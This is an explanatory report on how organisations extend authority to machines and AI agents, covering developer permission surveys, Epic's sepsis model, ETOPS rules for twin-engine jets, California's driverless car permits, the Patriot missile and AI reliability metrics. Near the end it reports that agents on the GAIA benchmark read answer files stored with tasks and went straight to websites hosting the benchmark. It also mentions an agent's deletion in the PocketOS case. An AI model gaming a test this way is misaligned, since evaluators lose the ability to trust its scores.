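In 59% of the answers, developers asked for at least one of the last three features. These make the agent's mistakes smaller or easier to notice or repair, though not less likely, which can justify more authority at the same failure rate. A cap on payments likewise shortens the track record needed before delegation makes sense. One developer was willing to delegate much more, as long as the agent could not easily make a serious mistake unnoticed.

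The permission survey by Salerno and colleagues had similar results. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and over 80% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment or within a clearly limited area. Trust in the tool or its vendor, based on experience or reputation, influenced 57%. Limits on the damage an agent could do seem to have mattered to more people than confidence that it would behave as intended.

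Developers are less careful in practice than their stated requirements suggest. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, only slightly lower than the 67% among the rest. Code review catches errors in the finished program, but it would not have caught the PocketOS deletion, because the damage came from an action the agent took while working.

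In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness. People who work more intensively with agents may simply hear more stories about them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did become more careful after reading "horror stories", but the survey does not support the idea that hearing about a visible failure is usually enough to make people withdraw authority.

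### The sepsis model that came with the software

Hospitals have adopted predictive AI on a large scale, and the best-known case involves a statistic that did not hold up. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat when doctors catch it early. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offered a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

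Researchers applied Epic's sepsis model to 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, while the company's fact sheet had put it at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

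Epic disputed the study, but one of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company wasn't wrong in its own analysis. The two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, with Epic relying on billing codes that the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Wong and colleagues also excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. An alert that arrives after treatment has begun can count as a correct prediction, even though it doesn't help the doctor decide what to do. A large track record can therefore be accurate by its own definitions without measuring what an organisation needs to know.

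Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. By then, over half of American hospitals used the model. Its accuracy varied between the nine hospitals and was worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan. A hospital deciding how far to rely on the scores therefore needs to know how accurate they are for its own patients, which a single corrected figure would not have shown.

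A hospital can run a useful local test with 100 cases of sepsis. If its true figure were 0.63, it would usually measure that to within about 0.06, which is enough to distinguish it from 0.76. If 7% of hospitalisations involve sepsis, the test would need about 1,400 hospitalisations, and the Michigan study had 27 times as many. Deciding from the records who had sepsis and when it began is harder than collecting enough cases, and requires clinical judgement.

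Many hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published such a test. In a passage quoted by Healthcare Innovation, Wong and colleagues pointed to loose federal rules and to how easily the model fitted into the record system. They did not measure either influence, but the explanation is plausible. A hospital that already runs Epic's software can switch on Epic's model without a new supplier or data connection.

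*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports survey results showing that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 79% had models from the company that supplied their health record system. Only 61% of the hospitals using models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have run these tests, which suggests that some of the others lacked the money or staff rather than the interest. The figures don't show whether a hospital tested a model before or after it began relying on it, or whether a poor result would have changed how it used the model.

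Hospitals in the sepsis case had a statistic from the seller, so the case doesn't show a vivid demonstration outweighing statistics. Any hospital that relied on the fact sheet made the mistake of assuming that a figure obtained elsewhere, under a different definition, would apply to its own wards.

### Trial results in American cities and Brazilian towns

It is easier to see what happens to good evidence in governments, because some of them run controlled trials and then have to decide what to do with the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials, none involving AI, that 30 US cities had run with a "nudge unit", an organisation that tests small changes in how governments communicate with the public. A typical trial might compare two versions of a letter.

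The cities went on to use the tested change in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they used. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a communication the city already sent out. Cities adopted 67% of those changes but only 12% of the ones that had required a new communication. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. Improved wording stays in the template of a letter that goes out every year anyway, whereas somebody has to find the budget for a new letter and remember to send it again.

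The cities may still have considered the strength of the evidence. With only about 20 adoptions among 73 trials, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. If the trials had divided evenly between stronger and weaker evidence, and cities had adopted 35% of the changes with stronger evidence and 19% of those with weaker evidence, the difference could still have been due to chance. The gap between old and new communications is much too large to be due to chance, although the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways.

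Brazilian mayors responded more clearly to research. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, whereas students in the coin-spinning experiments gave far too little weight to the number of spins. On average, the mayors didn't distinguish between research from rich and poor countries.

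In the second experiment, the researchers told some mayors, chosen at random, about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities were ten percentage points more likely to send such letters than those of mayors who weren't told. Because the mayors were chosen at random, this is good evidence that research findings can cause a government to act, although about nine in ten of the informed mayors did what they would have done anyway.

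The two studies can be reconciled. Hjort and colleagues measured whether evidence changes minds and, for one cheap and simple policy, whether it changes what policymakers do. The American cities were already interested enough to run a trial, but most of them didn't use the results when that meant setting up something new. A mayor can believe a finding and care about its sample size, but the town may still have nobody to put it into practice.

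Convenience can therefore outweigh good evidence or substitute for it. The American cities failed to adopt useful changes that were less convenient to make. Hospitals may have adopted a weak model partly because it was already part of the software. An AI system that takes over one step of an existing process is likewise easier to adopt than one that requires a new process, just as a revised letter was easier to adopt than a new one. It has this advantage even if it is unreliable and the other system has an excellent track record.

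### What is missing on demonstrations and peers

There is little evidence from organisations about the other influences on adoption. Practitioners' accounts collected in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) come closest to showing the effect of an early success. Many teams expected rapid progress once an agent had shown some initial value, but their first deployments then exposed instability and gaps in their tools. This is consistent with people taking a success as proof of reliability. However, it is unclear from the accounts how many teams reacted this way, or how many saw a promising first result and stayed cautious.

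The influence of other organisations is just as hard to isolate. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57% cared about trust in the tool or vendor, but the question combined respondents' own experience with reputation. Hospitals may well have been reassured that hundreds of others had adopted Epic's model. That would have been weak evidence, because a hospital that has not tested a model on its own patients can tell others only that it bought the model. Results from a hospital with similar patients would be a much better guide.

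There is broader evidence that people rely on their own experience, from both usage logs and practitioners' reports, though it covers only people who kept using the product. Unlike vendors' figures, this experience comes from the user's own work, but few people keep records of it. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most of the others would have to judge the agent's past actions from memory.

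None of these studies recorded whether the people who approved an AI system had first watched a vendor demonstrate it, so they can't show whether demonstrations influence organisations more than statistics do. Organisations could help answer this by recording, before each purchase, which evidence the decision-makers had seen (a demonstration, a trial on their own data, a benchmark score or another customer's results), and then how much authority they gave the system. These records would still need careful interpretation, because a company may ask for a demonstration only of a product it already expects to buy.

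## How do high-risk fields extend a machine's authority in stages?

High-risk fields usually start a machine on a limited task, count its failures, and widen the task once the failure rate is low enough. US regulators used this approach to let twin-engine airliners fly further from land, and California uses a looser version for driverless cars. The Patriot air-defence missile, by contrast, had wide authority but no reliable count of its errors, and it shot down friendly aircraft. Each case raises the question of how far tests can replace years of service.

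### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

Regulators of aircraft engines had to decide how far to rely on a machine when nobody can step in if it fails. Delegating authority to AI raises a similar question, although engines don't make decisions. US rules have long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, traces how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created an exception, called ETOPS, for aircraft and airlines that met extra conditions.

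In 1985 the FAA extended the limit to 120 minutes. Each combination of aircraft and engine first needed 250,000 engine-hours of service, with no more than 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and each airline needed a year's experience flying that combination. In 1988 the FAA allowed 180 minutes if the shutdown rate was no higher than 0.02 per 1,000 hours and the airline had already flown under the 120-minute limit for a year. For aircraft approved to go beyond 180 minutes, the FAA (2007) set the maximum shutdown rate at 0.01 per 1,000 hours.

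| Permitted time from an airport | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours | Chance that the second engine also stops on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (piston engines, 1952) | 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The last column assumes that engines fail independently and that the aircraft needs the full permitted time to reach an airport. The permitted time grew fourfold while the shutdown rate fell by a factor of 25, so each extension came with a lower risk of losing both engines.

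An engine could still meet a threshold partly by luck. If it had five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, its rate would be 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate would be 0.042. Counting shutdowns after approval, when the rate still has to stay low, partly makes up for this uncertainty. The FAA's *Appendix K* uses a 12-month rolling average for all such aircraft worldwide.

Early service revealed problems that engine tests could not. Between May 1985 and December 1986, 25 of about 13,000 ETOPS flights had a reportable problem, six of them more than 60 minutes from an airport. An FAA official admitted being "a little surprised" at how often engines had problems in the first six months. In three cases, maintenance problems had left an engine short of oil.

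Critics also found gaps in the rules. According to a 1987 study that the FAA commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, strong headwinds could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, but the cargo fire suppression equipment lasted little longer than 120 minutes. The FAA didn't require airlines to practise long flights on one engine, so an airline might try the procedure for the first time with passengers on board. The agency at first resisted releasing the study to the pilots' union.

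### The Boeing 777

The 1988 rules required airlines to fly a new aircraft for a year before getting 120-minute approval and for two years before getting 180-minute approval. Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval on its first day of service. The FAA had already rejected two similar proposals from engine makers because their engines did not perform as well as promised.

Boeing built a $370 million laboratory to test the 777's systems together. *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (The Seattle Times, 1993), the company's reply to critics, promised more than 70 new tests of the engines and more than 140 of other systems. Boeing ran an engine through 3,000 cycles of use, reasoning that 97% of propulsion problems appear within that many. The FAA's conditions also required Boeing to change the design to eliminate the known causes of earlier shutdowns, and to prove a fix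 for every relevant problem found in testing.

The test aircraft also made eight three-hour flights on one engine. These demonstrations showed that the 777 could fly that long on one engine, but not how often it would have to.

The rest of the test flying could not show that the engines met the threshold either. By 1995 the test aircraft had flown about 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, the rule of three would only put the shutdown rate below 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is 25 times the threshold. The approval therefore depended heavily on what engineers knew about the design and about the failures of earlier engines. That knowledge played much the same role as prior confidence does in Zhao and colleagues' method.

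The FAA found the Airbus A320's engine record encouraging. After four months of service, the shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the threshold, and it took 16 months to reach an acceptable level. But the engines had shut down only twice in two years. A single shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours produces a rate of 0.14, so the FAA concluded that the engines had been reliable from the start and the early figure was misleading.

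Many people were unconvinced. Richard Livingston, who chaired an airline passengers' association, said that "no amount of testing can take the place of real life". Airbus also objected, though it was selling a four-engine competitor that didn't need ETOPS approval. European regulators compromised by offering 120-minute ETOPS approval at first and 180-minute approval after 20,000 hours of service, or 50,000 hours for the version with an all-new engine. Norris wrote in 1995 that British Airways had dropped its plan to start the aircraft on ETOPS routes.

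In May 1995 the FAA allowed the twin-engine Boeing 777 to fly routes up to 180 minutes from the nearest suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. United Airlines, the first operator, kept to 120 minutes for a few months to satisfy its pilots. In 2003 one of its 777s lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. Defense Daily put the engine shutdown rate in recent years for twin-engine planes approved for such routes at about 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. At that rate, 1,000 long flights a day would still produce roughly one shutdown a week.

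DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. He excluded the British Airways 777 that crashed just short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, because it was already landing when ice restricted the fuel supply to both engines. That is a fair reading of the rules, but the crash shows that two engines can fail for the same reason.

A low engine shutdown rate is also weak evidence that new technology elsewhere in the aircraft is reliable. Boeing designed the 787 for ETOPS from the beginning too, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery failures, the first time they had grounded an entire airliner model since 1979.

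### California's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles makes autonomous vehicle companies pass through three stages. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the mileage required under rules adopted that April.

| Stage | Who can take over | Main evidence needed to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver in the driver's seat | A safety case and proof that the company can pay for damage |
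| Driverless testing | Nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 miles with a test driver, and a safety case |
| Commercial service | Nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 driverless miles, a safety case, and data on crashes, hard braking and stranded cars |

Heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles at each stage, and most of those miles can be in other states. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

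These distances are too short to measure safety precisely. Fifty thousand miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study. The mileage requirement can catch a very poor system, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case to tell a mediocre one from a good one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define that phrase. California has set the required mileage in advance but not the acceptable failure rate. This lets the DMV respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but a company can't know beforehand how good its system has to be.

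The new rules do improve the count. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a report whenever a test driver takes over because of a system failure, regardless of what a simulation suggests would have happened without the takeover. Under the old rules, Waymo could leave most such takeovers out of its 2016 figures. Companies must also report their test mileage every month, listing driverless and supervised miles separately, as the IIHS researchers wanted.

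Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to change its approved operating conditions after entering commercial service needs an updated safety case and, for most cars, another 25,000 test miles. That is half the original requirement, so the rule in effect counts each of the original required miles as half a mile toward the new approval.

The best-known withdrawal of authority came under the earlier rules. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to expand driverless service in San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The California DMV's *GM Cruise Order of Suspension Driverless Testing* states that Cruise failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre at a meeting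 the next day.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits immediately and with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It had also found the cars unsafe, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

The crash exposed a fault that might recur in any Cruise car after a similar collision. The omission did wider damage, because the regulator relied on Cruise's own reports for much of what it knew about the fleet.

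The 2026 rules also list smaller penalties. The department can cut the number of cars, limit their hours or area, or require a driver on board. It normally has to give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, but must act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can't resume suspended testing until it has explained how it fixed the problem.

### The Patriot missile

The Patriot's early track record was impressive, but nobody could verify it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriots fired at Iraqi Scud missiles aimed at Saudi Arabia and Israel. That February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. By 1992 the Army had lowered its estimate to just over 70% success in Saudi Arabia and just over 40% in Israel.

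That September the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, published *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*. It found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead. Patriot may have destroyed warheads in other engagements too, but nobody had collected the data needed to tell. In some cases, radar data proved that a Patriot had come close to a Scud but not that it had destroyed the warhead.

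During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. British investigators found that the system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile and that the Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The investigators criticised the overly broad classification criteria, the crew's training and several other factors.

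A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when crews would have only seconds to respond. But in 2003 Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile they engaged, even a very low rate of misidentification could kill people. Success against missiles was therefore the wrong evidence for judging how safely Patriots would treat friendly aircraft. The task force thought the system had done well against missiles but still recommended giving operators more control.

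### The parts of a staged system

ETOPS and California's permits have the same basic parts, though ETOPS has clearer thresholds and California has more ways to withdraw authority.

| Part | ETOPS | California |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Minutes from an airport | Approved areas, speeds, hours and conditions |
| Measured rate | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Crashes and system failures, reported alongside miles |
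| Threshold set beforehand | 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01 | A fixed mileage, but no fixed failure rate |
| Response to failures | The fleet's rate must stay low after approval | Restriction or suspension, at once for an imminent hazard |

A company could use these parts to control an AI agent that pays refunds. Suppose checking a refund costs $2 and a wrong refund costs its full value. Under the earlier formula, 3L/c, the agent would need 150 clean refunds before it could pay up to $100 without review, 1,500 for up to $1,000, and 15,000 for up to $10,000. Small refunds should count only partly towards the larger limits, since large ones may attract more determined fraud.

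The company also needs a rule for when to go back a stage. At the $1,000 limit, the acceptable error rate is one in 500. Suppose the company audits 1,000 refunds and lowers the limit if it finds five or more errors. An agent with exactly the acceptable error rate would have its limit lowered about 5% of the time, and an agent with five times that rate would have it lowered 97% of the time. Without the audit, the company might never learn of the errors.

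### A formal policy for AI

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes letting an AI's authority rise and fall with the evidence instead of moving through fixed stages. The main example is an investment portfolio. The organisation blends the AI's recommendation with one from a process it has already validated:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × validated recommendation

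The AI has no authority when α is 0 and full authority when α is 1. The policy chooses α by weighing expected returns against several penalties. One of these grows with α and with a quantity Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

H × (1 + D) × C

H is how uncertain the organisation is about the state of the market, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects given those beliefs. A cautious organisation can give this penalty more weight. The table shows average annual growth over 500 simulated runs of each scenario.

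| Quality of the AI | Validated process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Compared with full delegation, the policy lowers growth by 2.8 percentage points a year if the AI is perfect and raises it by 8.1 points if the AI is fragile. If those were the only two possibilities, the policy would give higher average growth whenever the chance of a fragile AI was above about 26%.

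Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules, and it came first in three of four scenarios. But the scoring used the kind of objective the policy is built to maximise. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy only tied with a simple rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

The policy assumes that a validated alternative is always available and that the two recommendations can be mixed. Mixing is possible for an investor, who can buy half of what an AI recommends, but not for a Patriot crew deciding whether to launch a missile. The organisation must also be able to list the possible states of the world and estimate the loss in each.

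The policy also assumes, less obviously, that the AI's evidence should shape the organisation's beliefs. It is meant to ignore the AI's stated confidence, but it uses the probabilities the AI assigns to each state. Suppose the organisation thinks a calm market and a crisis are equally likely, and counts a crisis as a loss of 1 and a calm market as 0. If the AI gives a 60% probability of calm, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.40. If it gives 99%, Belief-at-Risk drops to about 0.001, even if the AI is wrong. Dixon's framework tracks the AI's past reliability separately, and an organisation would need that check to catch a confidently mistaken AI.

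### When waiting also does harm

Holding back a good machine has drawbacks too. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that driverless trucking advanced in Texas while California effectively barred it. The first ETOPS flight, from Boston to Paris, burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than the three-engine aircraft that usually flew the route. Delay can also lead to deaths and injuries. If Waymo's crash figures hold, human drivers would have about 31 more injury crashes than its cars over every 10 million miles.

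Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city, and a new driverless fleet is equally likely to halve that number or double it. Replacing all the drivers at once would lead to 125 expected injuries in the first year. Replacing a tenth of them would lead to 102.5. The small fleet would injure about five people if it is safer than human drivers and 20 if it is more dangerous, which is usually a large enough difference to tell which is true. The city could then expand the fleet or scrap it, and expect 75 injuries a year. Compared with keeping the human drivers, the trial adds 2.5 expected injuries in the first year and prevents 25 in each later year.

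Once the results are in, though, keeping a good fleet at a tenth of its full size for another year means 95 injuries instead of 50. A threshold set beforehand also helps prevent this delay, because it gives the regulator a reason to expand the fleet on time and makes it harder to keep asking for more evidence.

When failures are very rare, a small trial could take decades to produce enough evidence, and regulators may have to accept tests in place of a service record, as the FAA did with the 777. Boeing's test programme added nine months to the aircraft's certification and took 120,000 hours of FAA staff time, about three times as much as for any other aircraft. But it spared airlines a two-year wait for 180-minute approval.

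## What should an AI evaluation measure to show reliability?

To show reliability, an evaluation has to run the same tasks several times, vary the conditions, and record which tasks fail and how much harm the failures do. A single average score leaves this out. AI models have become much more accurate since 2024, but broader tests still reveal failures that matter to anyone planning to let one work unsupervised.

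### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two AI agents each complete 80% of their tasks. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. The steady agent always completes the same 80% of tasks and fails the others. The table compares their chances of succeeding at least once in five attempts at the same task (pass@5) and of succeeding all five times (pass^5).

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
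|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The erratic agent looks almost perfect by pass@5, which is what a seller shows by making five attempts and presenting the best one.

Given five different tasks picked at random, each agent completes all five about 33% of the time. The steady agent is better only when similar tasks recur, because its user can learn which ones not to give it. But if checking is easy and catches every error, the erratic agent is better, because it will solve nearly every task within five attempts.

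Evaluators have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the average score to the fifth power would give 33% for both agents, which is far too low for the steady one. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the standard estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^5 is 6/56, or 11%.

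Repeated runs leave less money for new tasks. An evaluator who can afford 500 runs could try 500 tasks once or 100 tasks five times. For the steady agent, the standard error of the average score would be about 2 percentage points with 500 tasks and 4 points with 100. But the evaluator needs repeated runs to tell whether the agent is steady.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure the four parts of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) with twelve scores. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

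| Part | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the kinds of action are from run to run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How few changes turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between runs |
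| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has higher stated confidence than a random failure |
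| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

An agent can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always gives its confidence as 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which outputs to check.

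The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters. But a high safety score can also hide violations, because it multiplies the violation rate by the average severity. One agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, scores 0.97 for safety although it broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about 0.5.

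The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests for refunds and changes to bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Such errors distort measures of predictability as well as accuracy, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

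Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures well, but some still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

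Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard completed 80% of its tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. A user who checked only the outputs the agent was least sure of would catch only slightly more errors than someone who checked at random.

### Problems with the metrics

A poor agent can score well on outcome consistency because failing every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completed 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14. The score can also fall when a model improves. A model that always fails a task scores 1 on that task, while a successor that succeeds in two of five runs scores 0.04.

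An early version of the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Four outside readers noticed the mistake. Under the corrected formula, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

The corrected score still tends to overstate how consistent an agent will be in future runs. An agent with an even chance of success has a true consistency of 0, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because chance alone makes some sets of runs look consistent. The Princeton team says it wanted to describe the runs it had observed, but someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know about future runs.

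Predictability also depends on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues suggest when they describe the metrics as independent of it. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.84, while one that is right half the time and always reports 50% gets 0.75. Neither agent's confidence helps distinguish the tasks it got right from the ones it got wrong. The agent with 80% accuracy on the dashboard scored 0.81, so it would have scored higher by reporting 80% confidence on every task.

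The evidence is also narrow. A steady agent whose true success rate is 80% could easily score from 72% to 88% on only 26 τ-bench tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one software set-up per benchmark and that an AI model judged the safety violations.

While auditing the GAIA set-up, the team found that a file stored with each task contained its answer, and that in many cases agents had gone straight to websites that hosted the benchmark. The team blocked both routes to the answers in the final version of the study. It also fixed a fault in the test software that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. Anyone reading a reliability score should therefore ask whether someone has examined both the successes and the failures.

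### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. Neither measures how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish tasks faster than people do.

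METR's figures for GPT-5, reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), show how much the time horizon depends on the required success rate. The horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Even 80% is low for unsupervised work. By the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, leaving the agent unchecked at that rate makes sense only if a failure costs less than five times as much as a check.

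METR's method fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. Extending GPT-5's curve gives time horizons for stricter success requirements.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | extrapolation |
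| 99% | about 30 seconds | extrapolation |

The extrapolated rows are only illustrative. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming such a regular curve. As the time humans needed for a task rose from about 2 to 30 minutes, tasks became hardly any more difficult for AI. A model that succeeds on 80% of 25-minute tasks may therefore do only slightly better on 3-minute ones, so giving it shorter tasks would do little to make it more reliable.

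METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 independent tasks completed without a failure, which is more tasks than Fithian's analysis included. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate.

A time horizon also doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average would be 50% and its pass^5 about 34%. The "always" groups are uncertain because METR usually runs each task only six times. An agent with an 89% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six runs about half the time.

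By 2026, METR's original tasks were too easy for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a task one can safely delegate today.

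In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

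### Epoch AI's test on its own work

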